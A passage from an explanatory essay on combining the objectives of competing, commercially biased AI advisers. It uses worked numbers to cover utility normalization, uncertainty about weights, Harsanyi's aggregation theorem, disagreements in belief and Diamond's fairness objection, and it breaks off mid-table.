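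Peitler and Schlag borrow another economist's example about five kindergarten children to show why unavailable options can matter. Under option x, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only outcomes on the scale, each child gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes unavailable outcomes in which one of the other four children dies instead, one toy becomes a tiny part of each child's range, and y wins by almost 5 to 4.

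Additional outcomes can also make the result worse. In the three-treatment example, both systems' utilities run from 1 to 9, so giving them the same range and equal weights leads to c. Suppose a fourth outcome, d, is worth −71 to the first system and 1 to the second, perhaps because it is a treatment that would ruin the first company. The first system's range grows from 8 to 80, while the second's stays at 8.

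| Outcome | Second system | First system without d | Sum without d | First system with d | Sum with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| c | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.975 | 1.725 |
| d | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The rule now chooses b, although neither system's utilities for a, b or c have changed and d ranks last. In the original units, the first system's weight has fallen to a tenth of the second's. Scaling both systems to equal ranges gives the first company's ruin no more importance than the second company's loss of a sale, so the first system's smaller preferences hardly count. The rule switches from c to b as soon as the first system's utility for d is below −15.

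If the rule bases the scales only on the available options, the second company can change the choice from c to b by adding d to the menu. This raises its own system's utility from 7 to 9, even though nobody chooses d. Basing the scales on all possible outcomes prevents this, but then someone has to decide what counts as possible. If an AI system can affect many things, there may always be a worse outcome that nobody has listed.

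### Giving every system the same variance

Another rule gives each system's utilities the same variance, which is their average squared distance from the mean. It divides each utility function by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so the scaling depends on all the outcomes instead of just the best and the worst. For the original three treatments, both systems have a standard deviation of about 3.4, and equal weights again choose c.

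If all four treatments count equally, adding d raises the first system's standard deviation to about 33.3 and the second's to about 3.6. The rule then chooses b, as it does with equal ranges. But variance can also take probabilities into account. If d has a probability of 1% and the other treatments 33% each, the first system's standard deviation is about 8.3, and the rule chooses c again. The range does not depend on d's probability, as long as d remains on the list.

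The right probabilities to use are not obvious, since the doctor's decision determines which treatment the patient gets. Giving every outcome equal probability avoids this question but makes the result depend on how we describe the outcomes. For example, listing two identical versions of treatment a raises the first system's weight by about 9% relative to the second's. The range doesn't change when an outcome is listed twice.

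No normalization can determine a particular person's values, because it uses only the AI systems' utilities. Suppose someone rates the three treatments at 8, 2 and 7, and so prefers *a*. These ratings are an exact blend of the original two systems' utilities, with weights of ⅞ and ⅛. Both rules would nevertheless choose *c* for this person, as they would for the doctor.

### Retraining one system can change every weight

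Harsanyi's theorem deals with one set of preferences at a time, which Peitler and Schlag call a single-profile setting. It shows that weights exist for that set, but not that the same weights will work after someone's preferences change. Peitler and Schlag's own theorems also use conditions that link different sets of preferences. One requires the group's ranking to stay the same if individuals swap preferences, which helps to force equal weights on everyone's normalized utility. A person's values don't have to follow such a rule when the AI systems change.

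Suppose the first company retrains its system so that it rates the rival's drug as the doctor does. The system still overrates its own drug, so its utilities are now 9, 5 and 7. The second system's are still 1, 9 and 7, and the doctor's are still 5, 5 and 7. The weights that fit change from ½ and ½ to 2 and 1, with a constant of −14:

2 × (9, 5, 7) + 1 × (1, 9, 7) − 14 = (5, 5, 7)

The second system's weight has doubled, although neither that system nor the doctor has changed. The retrained system now rates b two points below c instead of six, so it needs more weight to offset the second system's bias towards b. This extra weight also favours a, so the second system needs more weight to offset that.

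The retrained system is closer to the doctor's values than the old one, but the old weights no longer reproduce those values. Weighting each system by half now gives a, b and c scores of 5, 7 and 7, so b ties with c. If the weights must add up to 1, the smallest possible ε rises from 0 to ⅔. If they can have any total, some blend still matches the doctor's values exactly, but only until the second company makes the same improvement. The market then consists of the two systems from earlier that overrate only their own company's drug, and no blend of those favours c.

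## What to do when the weights are unknown

A user of competing AI systems doesn't need to know the weights that fit their values, because the proof that competition helps them only requires that such weights exist. But someone who wants to calculate a choice from the systems' objectives does need to know them. Suppose a colleague of the doctor is sure that their values are a blend of the two original systems' utilities, but thinks the weights are equally likely to be 0.9 on the first system and 0.1 on the second, or the reverse.

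| Option | Value with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Value with weights 0.1 and 0.9 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8.2 | 1.8 | 5 | 1.8 |
| b | 1.8 | 8.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Coin toss between a and b | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| c | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

### Averaging the weights

The obvious response is to treat the weights like any other unknown and maximize expected value. A blend is linear in its weights, so this is the same as using the average weights:

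½ × (0.9U₁ + 0.1U₂) + ½ × (0.1U₁ + 0.9U₂) = ½U₁ + ½U₂

The colleague should then take c, as the doctor does. The spread of the possible weights makes no difference as long as their average stays the same.

Treatment c is not the best option under either pair of weights, so the colleague knows that some other treatment would suit them better. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend choices of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. In one of their cases, Susan doesn't know whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Two of her three options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should choose the third.

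A rule that always follows the most probable theory can never recommend such a hedge. Its recommendations also depend on how finely we divide the theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who gives 2% probability to one theory and 1% to each of 98 slightly different versions of a rival theory. The rule follows the first theory, even though the other 98 all disagree with it and have a combined probability of 98%. The problem is worse for weights, because they vary continuously and nobody has much reason to believe that a weight is exactly 0.9.

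### The average depends on the unit

Only the ratio of the weights affects the colleague's preferences, so they could also give the first system a weight of 1. The second system's weight is then either 1/9 or 9, which averages to about 4.56. With weights of 1 and 4.56, treatments a, b and c are worth about 13.6, 42 and 38.9, so the colleague should choose b. If they instead give the second system a weight of 1 and average the possible weights of the first, they should choose a.

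This happens because fixing the first system's weight at 1 divides the first possible utility function by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, which makes the second function nine times as large relative to the first. The result is the same as if the colleague had kept the original weights and been 90% sure of the second pair.

The effect of requiring the weights to add up to 1 depends on the units of the AI systems' utilities, so the requirement isn't neutral. If we multiply the first system's numbers by ten, the possible weights become 0.09 and 0.1, or 0.01 and 0.9. Rescaling each pair to add up to 1 and averaging again gives about 0.24 and 0.76, which narrowly favours a over c.

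The same problem arises in ethics. *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering, gives the example of someone who can spare either one human or two elephants from temporary pain. This person thinks each elephant is equally likely to count as much as the human or only a quarter as much. If the human counts as 1, the two elephants together count as either 2 or ½, which averages to 1.25, so helping the elephants seems better. If the two elephants together count as 1, the human counts as either ½ or 2, which also averages to 1.25, so helping the human seems better.

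The essay argues that the calculation is sound when the uncertainty is purely factual. Suppose value depends only on how many neurons of a certain kind are firing, and we know this number for humans but not for elephants. A human's value then stays the same whatever we learn about elephants, so we can use it as the unit of measurement. According to Reducing Suffering, no fact makes one unit the right one when we are unsure which moral view to hold.

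The colleague's case could be of either kind. Suppose they would pay $640 to get a instead of b if the first weights are right, and $640 to get b instead of a if the second are right. If a dollar matters equally to them in both cases, money provides a common unit. The two possible utility functions then have equal ranges, as in the table, and averaging favours c. But if they are unsure what to value, they may also be unsure how much a dollar should matter.

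MacAskill and colleagues recommend averaging only when the theories' units are comparable. They argue that they often are, and that there is a principled way to put theories on a common scale when they aren't. Normalization rules that give both possible utility functions the same range or variance lead to c here, but they have the drawbacks described earlier.

*Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) derives the common unit from a person's overall ranking of lotteries. The book applies Harsanyi's theorem to a person who is unsure between several theories of value, with the theories taking the place of the members of society. If the person's ranking meets the expected-utility axioms and respects whatever the theories agree on, it maximizes a weighted sum of the theories' values. Two differences in value are then defined as equally large if they count equally in the person's overall judgments.

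If the colleague chooses c, for example, their judgment must give the first possible utility function between about 19% and 81% of the total weight. Using the first system's weight as the unit gave that function only 10%, so anyone confident in choosing c can reject that unit.

We can't tell from the choice of c how much of this weight reflects a utility function's probability and how much reflects its scale. Riedener proves a version of the theorem that leaves the two combined, but prefers to separate them where possible, because we can then criticize someone for believing an implausible theory. We can learn from evidence without separating them. Evidence that is twice as likely under one pair of weights as under the other doubles the ratio of the first pair's combined weight to the second's, however much of each combined weight is probability and however much is scale.

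The philosopher Brian Hedden objects that people have few intuitions about what is best given their moral uncertainty, and that a theory was supposed to supply those judgments. Riedener replies that many cases are easy. For example, most people who are unsure about the value of equality would still prefer an equal distribution to a grossly unequal one with a marginally higher total. In harder cases, the lack of an intuition may mean there is no fact to discover. This reply is reasonable, but it means the method can't help someone who has no view about c before doing the calculation.

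Reducing Suffering suggests treating the possible views as factions that bargain with each other. Here, both factions prefer c to a coin toss between their favourites, whatever units they use, so c is a natural compromise.

### Guarding against the worst weights

A more cautious person could score each option by the lowest value it gets under any plausible weights. Researchers in operations management use this approach, called robust optimization. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) applies it to hospital planning with weights generated by language models. For an outpatient clinic, it treats weights as plausible if they fall within a range of percentiles of the generated weights. For an emergency department, it uses a bootstrap interval, calculated by resampling the data many times to see how much the result varies.

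In the colleague's case, this rule assigns 1.8 to each of a and b and 7 to c, so it selects c. It assigns 5 to a coin toss between a and b, more than it assigns to either treatment alone. Independence requires someone who is indifferent between a and b to be indifferent between either one and the toss. The rule violates this requirement, so no utility function can represent the preferences of someone who follows it, and no weighted blend can match them.

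If c is unavailable, the rule recommends tossing the coin. If it lands on a, the colleague has learned nothing about their weights, so treatment a is still worth only 1.8 by this rule and another toss is worth 5. They would rather toss again, and the same is true after every toss, so they have to commit to the result in advance. They randomize only to guard against the wrong weights, not to give people a fair chance, as some lotteries do.

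Milder caution has a similar effect. Riedener considers someone who takes the square root of an option's expected value under each theory before averaging across theories. With the colleague's numbers, a and b each score about 2.10 and the coin toss scores about 2.24. Riedener sees the conflict with independence as a reason to reject such caution, but acknowledges that others see cases like this as a reason to doubt independence.

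The worst-case rule's choice also depends on the units. With the first system's weight fixed at 1, the lowest values of a, b and c are about 9.1, 2 and 7.8, so the rule chooses a, whereas averaging in the same unit chose b. Adding a constant to one system's values can also change the rule's choice, which it can't do under averaging. Subtracting 6 from every value in the table's second column of numbers changes none of the preferences it represents, but the lowest values become −4.2, 1.8 and 1, so the rule chooses b.

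If the colleague knows only that the weights add up to 1, an option's lowest possible value is the lower of the two systems' expected utilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives this result for problems with a series of decisions. It also notes that the worst-case rule is less reliable than a fixed weighting at finding options that cannot be improved for one objective without harming another. Suppose a new version of c is worth 7 to the first system and 8 to the second. Its lowest value is still 7, so the rule ranks it no higher than c, even though it scores higher than c under any blend that gives the second system some weight.

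Competition still protects the user in the selection game. If every system weakly prefers one policy's results to another's, so does every blend, and the preferred policy's lowest value over all the blends is at least as high as the other's. The proof therefore still works, provided that the user can commit in advance to how they will act on the advice. It did not work for the earlier user whose utility for each outcome is the lower of the two systems' utilities, because that user takes the minimum before averaging.

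### Preferring only what every weighting prefers

The colleague could instead decline to choose a single number, and weakly prefer one lottery to another only if it is at least as good under every admissible pair of weights. They would then prefer c to the coin toss, because c scores 7 and the coin toss scores 5 under both pairs. But they couldn't rank any two of a, b and c, because the order reverses from one pair of weights to the other.

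These preferences fail completeness but meet the other expected-utility axioms. If the continuity axiom is strengthened slightly, any such preferences over finitely many outcomes correspond to a convex set of utility functions, which is a set that contains every weighted average of its members. The person weakly prefers L to M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility. In the colleague's case, the first weight can be any number from 0.1 to 0.9, and the second is 1 minus the first. Including the intermediate weights changes no preference, because an option that is better at both ends of the range is also better at every weight in between.

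This approach solves the problem of units, because changing one function's unit or zero can't change the rankings that all the functions share.

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the theorem to people like this. If each AI system has a single utility function, the unanimity condition holds exactly when every utility function in the person's set is a weighted blend of the systems' functions. The theorem therefore applies even if the person has no definite weights. The set can range from a single blend, as it does for the doctor, to all possible blends, in which case the person prefers only what the systems agree on.

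The AI systems may also lack a single ranking, as some language models seem to mix several. Each system then has its own set of utility functions. If the sets meet a technical condition, every function in the person's set combines one function from each system. Danan and colleagues show that the weights can depend on which functions are combined. For example, a person could give a system a weight of ¼ under one reading of its objective and ¾ under another, but reject the reverse assignment. We then can't describe the person's uncertainty by listing the possible weights and the possible objectives separately.

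The unanimity condition also lets a person have a firm preference where the systems they consult have none. Suppose both systems are undecided in the same way as the colleague, so neither can rank a against c. A person who is certain of the weights 0.9 and 0.1 still firmly prefers a to c. They meet the condition because they follow every preference the systems share, but they ignore the fact that neither system can rank these two options.

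Kurata and Nakamura propose a second condition to prevent this: if no system finds L at least as good as M, neither does the person. In the example, neither system finds a at least as good as c, so the person can't prefer a to c. In general, whichever utility function we pick from each system's set, the person's set must contain some weighted blend of those functions. The proof assumes that all the systems' functions strictly rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way, such as effective treatment and no treatment. If all the systems have the same set, the two conditions together require the person to have that set too, apart from changes of zero and unit.

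When each system has a single utility function, this second condition is easier to meet than unanimity, because only one function in the person's set has to be a blend. For example, someone torn between the doctor's utilities (5, 5, 7) and the patient's (7, 7, 5) can't rank c against the coin toss. Both systems prefer c, so unanimity fails. The person still meets the second condition, because they don't consider the toss at least as good as c.

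Leaving options unranked creates a practical problem, since the colleague still has to prescribe something. It can also weaken competition. Suppose the first system always leads the colleague to a. No other option is as good as a under the weights 0.9 and 0.1, so the second system can't make an offer that is better under every admissible weighting. If the colleague stays with their current adviser when the options are unranked, the first company gets its best possible result and never has to improve its advice. The colleague can't call this a mistake, but if the weights are really 0.1 and 0.9, they get 1.8 from a when c would have given them 7.

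### Learning the weights from judgments

The person may know what they prefer when the builder of an AI tool does not. Danan and colleagues mention this as a second reason to use sets of utility functions, since an observer may have identified only part of a person's complete preferences. The builder can then ask questions to narrow down the weights. If the weights add up to 1, someone who prefers a to b must give the first system more than ½, and someone who prefers a to c must give it more than ¾. Someone who prefers a lottery with an 80% chance of a and a 20% chance of b to c must give it more than about 0.92.

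The builder can also collect the person's ratings and choose the weights that make the blend fit those ratings best. Collina and colleagues used least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the blend and the ratings. This works well for two systems that differ as much as the original two, but not for systems that are nearly the same.

Suppose the first company also sells a newer version of its system, which rates treatments a, b and c at 9, 1 and 7.2. If the doctor rates the treatments at 5, 5 and 7, the only exact fit without a constant gives ½ to the first system, ½ to the second and nothing to the newer version. If the doctor instead rates c at 7.1, just a tenth of a point higher, the first system's ½ moves to the newer version.

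The change hardly matters for these three treatments. The two sets of weights predict the same ratings for a and b and differ by only 0.1 for c, so both rank c highest. But suppose the first system rates a new treatment at 12, the second at 6 and the newer version at 2. The original weights give it a rating of 9, well above c, while the other weights give it 4, well below c. The doctor's earlier ratings could have distinguished the two sets of weights only by the 0.1 difference for c, which is smaller than most people could report reliably.

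Testing the weights on cases held back from the fitting may not reveal the problem. In the persona experiments described earlier, the held-back scenarios and films came from the same collections as those used for fitting. The tests therefore show that a blend can predict judgments about similar cases, but provide less evidence about unfamiliar ones. The best fits on the moral scenarios also gave most personas no weight. A persona with no weight may be a near copy of one that has some, so having no weight doesn't mean it was further from the simulated person's values.

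Collina and colleagues point out that, for their guarantee to hold in the selection game, the blend has to fit only the outcomes that can occur in equilibrium or under the aligned policy. This helps if those outcomes resemble the cases used for fitting. But a company's system that helps discover new drugs may change which outcomes can occur, and a blend fitted to the old drugs could then fit the new ones poorly.

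A safer approach is to keep every set of weights that fits almost equally well. The two fits give the new treatment values of 4 and 9. Averaging (6.5) and the worst-case rule (4) would both choose c, while the unanimous rule would leave the new treatment and c unranked. The disagreement also makes the new treatment the better thing to ask the doctor about next, because a rough opinion would be enough to tell a 4 from a 9, while a new rating of c would have to be accurate to within a twentieth of a point.

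## When the person and the AI systems hold different beliefs

The unanimity test uses lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts, like those of a fair coin, but most real risks don't have agreed probabilities. For example, a doctor and two AI systems may each have a different estimate of how likely a patient is to have some condition. The test can then fail even if the doctor's values are an exact blend of the systems' objectives.

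Suppose a person's utility is half of the first system's plus half of the second's. A gamble gives the first system +1 and the second −1 if some event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't. It also costs each system 0.1. The first system thinks the event is 80% likely, so its expected gain is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) − 0.1 = 0.5

The second system thinks the event is only 20% likely, so its expected gain is also 0.5. Both systems prefer to gamble. The person loses 0.1 whatever happens, because the gains and losses of 1 cancel, leaving only the cost.

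Each system calculates its expected gain with its own probabilities, so the weighted sum of these gains is no longer the person's expected gain. This is also why the guarantee for users of competing AI systems depends on a shared prior (a common set of starting probabilities).

The same conflict can arise with the three treatments. Suppose the level of some marker in the patient's blood is either high or low, but doesn't affect how well any treatment works. The first system thinks a high level is 80% likely, and the second thinks it is 20% likely. One possible plan is to prescribe a if the level is high and b if it is low. Each system thinks this plan has an 80% chance of selecting its own company's drug, so each values the plan at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 and prefers it to c, which it values at 7. The doctor also values c at 7, but values the plan at 5 whatever the blood test shows. The two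 companies might therefore agree to recommend a plan that the doctor considers worse than c. If the two systems assigned the same probabilities, no such agreement could hurt the doctor unless it involved side payments.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to bring in enough goods and people to end a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside organization no reason to fund the bridge, because their reasons for wanting it conflict.

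*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing. If each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, each values the duel at 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 and prefers to fight, even though they can't both be right about their chances.

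Mongin shows that if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways and can divide events as finely as they like, almost any difference in their beliefs creates spurious agreements, in which they prefer the same option only because their different beliefs offset their different values. For someone who consults AI systems, this is more a practical problem than a moral one. Two systems may recommend the same plan because each expects it to favour its own company. The person can check for this by asking each system what it expects to happen, as well as what it recommends.

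### Why full unanimity leaves room for only one system

Suppose we still require full unanimity, meaning the person must accept whatever every system weakly prefers by its own beliefs. The three-treatment example shows why this can't work for the doctor.

The second system assigns 7 both to c and to a lottery with a one-quarter chance of a and a three-quarters chance of b. It is therefore indifferent between any two plans that lead only to c or to this lottery, whatever it believes about the marker. The first system assigns 7 to c and 3 to the lottery. Now compare two plans:

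- The doctor prescribes c if the marker is high and uses the lottery if it is low.
- The doctor prescribes c with a known probability r and uses the lottery otherwise.

The first system prefers the plan based on the marker if r is below 80%, and the other plan if r is above 80%. The second system is indifferent, so full unanimity requires the doctor to share the first system's preference in both cases. The doctor also prefers c to the lottery, by 7 to 5, so the doctor must believe that the chance of a high marker is exactly 80%. The same argument with the systems' roles reversed shows that the doctor must believe it is exactly 20%. These requirements contradict each other unless one system has a weight of zero, and the doctor gives each system a weight of ½.

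Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that under four assumptions a group must always take its beliefs from a single member. The first two are that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. The other two are that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that it never chooses an option when another is, in the members' own judgment, better for some of them and worse for none.

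*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1993) studies one fixed set of preferences at a time, as Harsanyi did. Suppose the individuals' beliefs differ and their utility functions are affinely independent. Then an observer who is indifferent whenever all the individuals are indifferent must copy one of them in some way. No observer can meet this condition and also give every individual some weight. When AI systems have affinely independent utilities, only those that share the person's beliefs can have a positive weight. If no two systems share the same beliefs, at most one can have a positive weight.

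This result requires independence. If both systems had the doctor's own utility function and disagreed only about the marker, the doctor could respect every unanimous preference by assigning the marker any probability between 20% and 80%.

Allowing the systems to be unsure of their probabilities helps only to a limited extent. Suppose the first system considers any probability from 50% to 70% possible, and the second any from 60% to 80%. Each prefers one plan to another only if it is at least as good at every probability in its range. Under an earlier theorem by Danan and colleagues, both systems can have positive weight in this case because their ranges overlap.

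Nakamura, in a version revised in February 2026, considers agents who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each agent assigns a penalty c(p) of zero or more to every probability distribution p, with zero for the most plausible. The agent weakly prefers one plan to another if, for every p,

expected utility of the first plan + c(p) ≥ expected utility of the second plan

A large penalty makes the inequality easier to meet, so implausible distributions have less influence. Nakamura shows that full unanimity again forces the person to give someone a weight of zero, unless all the agents share a most plausible distribution. Two systems don't meet this condition if the most plausible figure is 61% for one and 60% for the other, even if each considers the other's figure almost as plausible. It is still an open question whether a weaker unanimity condition could solve the problem for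 such agents.

A small disagreement is less harmful in practice than this suggests. Suppose the doctor thinks a high marker is 50% likely, while the two systems estimate 51% and 49%. Switching plans can gain a system at most 8 points at one marker level and lose it at most 8 at the other, so one percentage point of disagreement changes its expected gain by at most 0.16. If both systems expect to gain or break even, then by the doctor's probabilities neither has an expected loss of more than 0.16, and nor does the doctor, whose utility is the average of theirs. With estimates of 80% and 20%, the same calculation allows an expected loss of 4.8. The doctor's utilities for the treatments differ by only 2, so this limit gives no protection.

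### Requiring unanimity only where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler solve the problem by applying the unanimity condition only to options for which all the individuals agree on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, so is the observer. The condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the two gentlemen disagree about who will probably win.

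Harsanyi's theorem then applies to the remaining options, so the observer's utility function is a linear sum of the individuals' utility functions. The observer's probabilities must also be a linear sum of theirs. Suppose every individual thinks an event is 50% likely but the observer thinks it is 60% likely, and the observer prefers outcome x to outcome y. One bet leads to x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and another does the reverse. All the individuals are indifferent between the bets, but the observer prefers the first, which violates the condition. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to all events by assuming that events can be divided as finely as we like.

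The weights on beliefs add up to 1, but weights in either set can be negative unless further conditions hold. The weights on beliefs can also differ from the weights on utilities. For example, the doctor could weight the two systems' utilities equally but give the first system's beliefs a weight of 0.9 and the second's 0.1, which makes the doctor's probability of a high marker 74%.

The result about beliefs is less suitable for AI advice, because the doctor may have evidence that neither system has, such as from examining the patient, and might reasonably disagree with a probability that both systems accept. The doctor would then violate the restricted condition even though a blend of utilities still fits perfectly. A test only for a blend of utilities should use coin tosses or other lotteries whose probabilities the doctor also accepts.

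Other repairs apply the test to more options. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, require that a single belief could justify everyone's preference, even if nobody holds that belief. They argue that tastes can't be wrong, but that someone may be mistaken when a trade depends on incompatible beliefs. The plan based on the marker fails this requirement because the first system prefers it to c only if the probability of a high level is above 75%, and the second only if that probability is below 25%. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, instead consider only beliefs that society could find reasonable, and also derive separate averages of utilities and beliefs.

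Averaging probabilities before seeing new evidence can give a different result from averaging them afterward. Suppose the doctor gives each system's belief a weight of ½, which produces an average of 50%. Everyone then sees a test result that is four times as likely when the marker is high as when it isn't. Updating the average gives 80%, but updating each system's estimate first gives about 94% and 50%, which average to 72%. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that, under some mild conditions, a group can avoid such conflicts only by combining values linearly and beliefs geometrically. A geometric combination raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to add up to 1. In this example, it gives 80% whether the beliefs are combined before or after the update.

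### Different information and different priors

No average of the systems' beliefs is right when they disagree because they have seen different evidence. Mongin illustrates this with an urn of many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both are then asked whether the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two).

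Suppose two people each draw a ball. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the number of white balls drawn is only 10% likely to be even, because the other person probably drew a black one. Someone who drew a black ball thinks it is 90% likely. If both answer 10%, an observer who knows how the draws worked can infer that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. Any average of the two answers would still be 10%.

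The restricted unanimity condition gives the wrong answer here too. Both people assign a probability of 10% to an even number, so the condition applies to bets on it and requires the observer to accept that probability. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian Social Aggregation with Almost-Objective Uncertainty*, object that the condition can contradict what everyone would prefer after pooling their information. They add that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool that information.

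If the two people hear each other's answers, they reach the observer's conclusion themselves. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Mongin suspects that no fixed number of exchanges is enough in every case.

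The same can happen with AI systems. Suppose both systems initially thought a high marker was 50% likely. The first then saw evidence four times as likely if the marker is high, and the second saw separate evidence four times as likely if it is low, so their estimates became 80% and 20%. If they share their evidence, both return to 50%, value the plan based on the marker at 5, and prefer c, as the doctor does. But if they saw the same evidence and started from different priors, sharing it changes nothing, so both still prefer the plan and the doctor still opposes it.

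AI systems may also agree with each other because they have information that the doctor lacks. Suppose both have read a report that the patient is allergic to c, and so recommend another treatment. The doctor, who hasn't read it, prefers c. This disagreement isn't evidence against a blend, because the doctor might agree with both systems after reading the report. Before concluding that no blend exists, we have to give the doctor the same information or describe the outcomes completely, including whether the patient is allergic. Conversation with the systems can give the doctor that information only if they disclose it.

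### Weights that shift towards the better predictor

People who disagree because their priors differ may want to bet on who is right. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies what this means for a machine that serves two parties. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

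Sharing the cake gives each of them a utility of 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this. But no fixed weights on their utilities would lead the robot to do it. With more than two thirds of the weight on Alice, the robot always gives her the cake. With less than one third, it always gives Bob the cake, and in between it divides the cake equally.

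A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Critch proves that, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, every such policy maximizes

w₁ × P₁ × EU₁ + w₂ × P₂ × EU₂

where P₁ is the probability that the first party's prior gave to what the machine has observed so far, and EU₁ is the first party's expected utility by its own beliefs. P₂ and EU₂ are the second party's. The machine therefore gives more weight to the aims of whichever party predicted its observations better. If the two parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, and Harsanyi's fixed weights return.

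If the two drug companies jointly owned such a machine and started with equal weights, a high marker would change the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. The machine would then value a at 7.4, c at 7 and b at 2.6, so it would prescribe a. If the marker were low, it would prescribe b. Both systems prefer this plan, but the doctor opposes it. The formula suits a machine that serves the companies, but not one that serves the doctor.

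Varying the weights with the state of the world also avoids the impossibility results. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that the conflict disappears if the value of an outcome can depend on the state in any way. But then someone's preferences no longer reveal what probabilities they assign. Mongin's example is an insurer who can learn only how a panel of experts ranks possible insurance policies. Someone who asks several AI systems only for recommendations is in a similar position.

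The weights can shift a lot. Suppose the machine sees ten patients, and both companies treat the patients' markers as independent, with the first giving each marker an 80% chance of being high and the second 20%. If eight are high, the first company's prior gave these results 4⁶ = 4,096 times the probability that the second's did. The first company's share of the weight rises from 50% to about 99.98%, which leaves the second with almost no influence, even over questions unrelated to blood markers.

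Critch acknowledges that this policy is somewhat counterintuitive, but points out that both parties would want it when they design the machine. They would want it for conflicting reasons, however, so Mongin's objection applies. Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's priors and see no reason to revise them. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should try to learn from it before betting against him. Each party might also misreport its beliefs to gain influence. Critch and Russell add that the arrangement helps only if the parties still honour it after one of them has lost the bet.

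If the first system predicts blood markers better, the doctor should trust its forecasts more without giving its aims more weight. Its accuracy is no reason to care more about selling treatment a, so the doctor should still prescribe c.

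## Fair chances and compromise: Diamond's objection

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the person consulting the AI systems also has a utility function, so that person's preferences must meet the expected-utility axioms. The economist Peter Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that fair-minded preferences break one of these axioms. The example concerns a government with one good that it can't divide, and two people, A and B, who are alike in every relevant way. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, explain the conflict, which takes three steps:

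1. It is just as good for A to get the good as for B to get it.
2. Tossing a fair coin for the good is better than simply giving it to A, because the toss gives B a fair chance.
3. Independence implies that the toss is no better. Giving the good to A amounts to "A on heads, A on tails", and the toss only replaces A with B on tails. By the first step, that replacement makes no difference.

Anyone who accepts the first two steps has to reject independence. Their preferences then have no utility function, so no weighted sum can represent them.

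### A parent with one place to give

Suppose a parent has one place on a summer music course and two children who want it equally. Each child has an AI assistant whose utility is 1 if that child gets the place and 0 otherwise. The parent doesn't mind which child goes, but would rather toss a coin than choose.

If the parent's values were a weighted blend, sending the first child would be worth w₁ + k and sending the second w₂ + k. The parent is indifferent, so the weights must be equal. Calling both of them w, the toss is worth

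½ × (w + k) + ½ × (w + k) = w + k

which is the same as sending either child. The choice of weights isn't to blame, because every utility function values a toss between two equally good outcomes at exactly what each outcome is worth. The alignment error ε can't describe the problem either, since it measures the distance from the parent's utility function and this parent has none.

The unanimity test doesn't detect the problem. Any change that raises one child's chance of the place lowers the other's, so the two assistants never prefer the same change, and the parent never opposes a change they both prefer. The test is reliable only for people whose preferences meet the axioms.

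### Fair chances and fair results

A person can care about how equal people's chances are or about how equal their results are. Economists call the first concern ex ante, because it applies before the uncertainty ends, and the second ex post, because it applies after. Mongin and Pivato (2018) use this distinction to organize the debate over Harsanyi's theorem.

Suppose the family is choosing a holiday. The first child loves the seaside, the second loves the mountains, and neither is excited by a city break. The assistants' numbers are the same as in the three-treatment example, except that the city break is worth 4 to both instead of 7.

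| Option | First assistant | Second assistant | Smaller expected utility | Expected smaller utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
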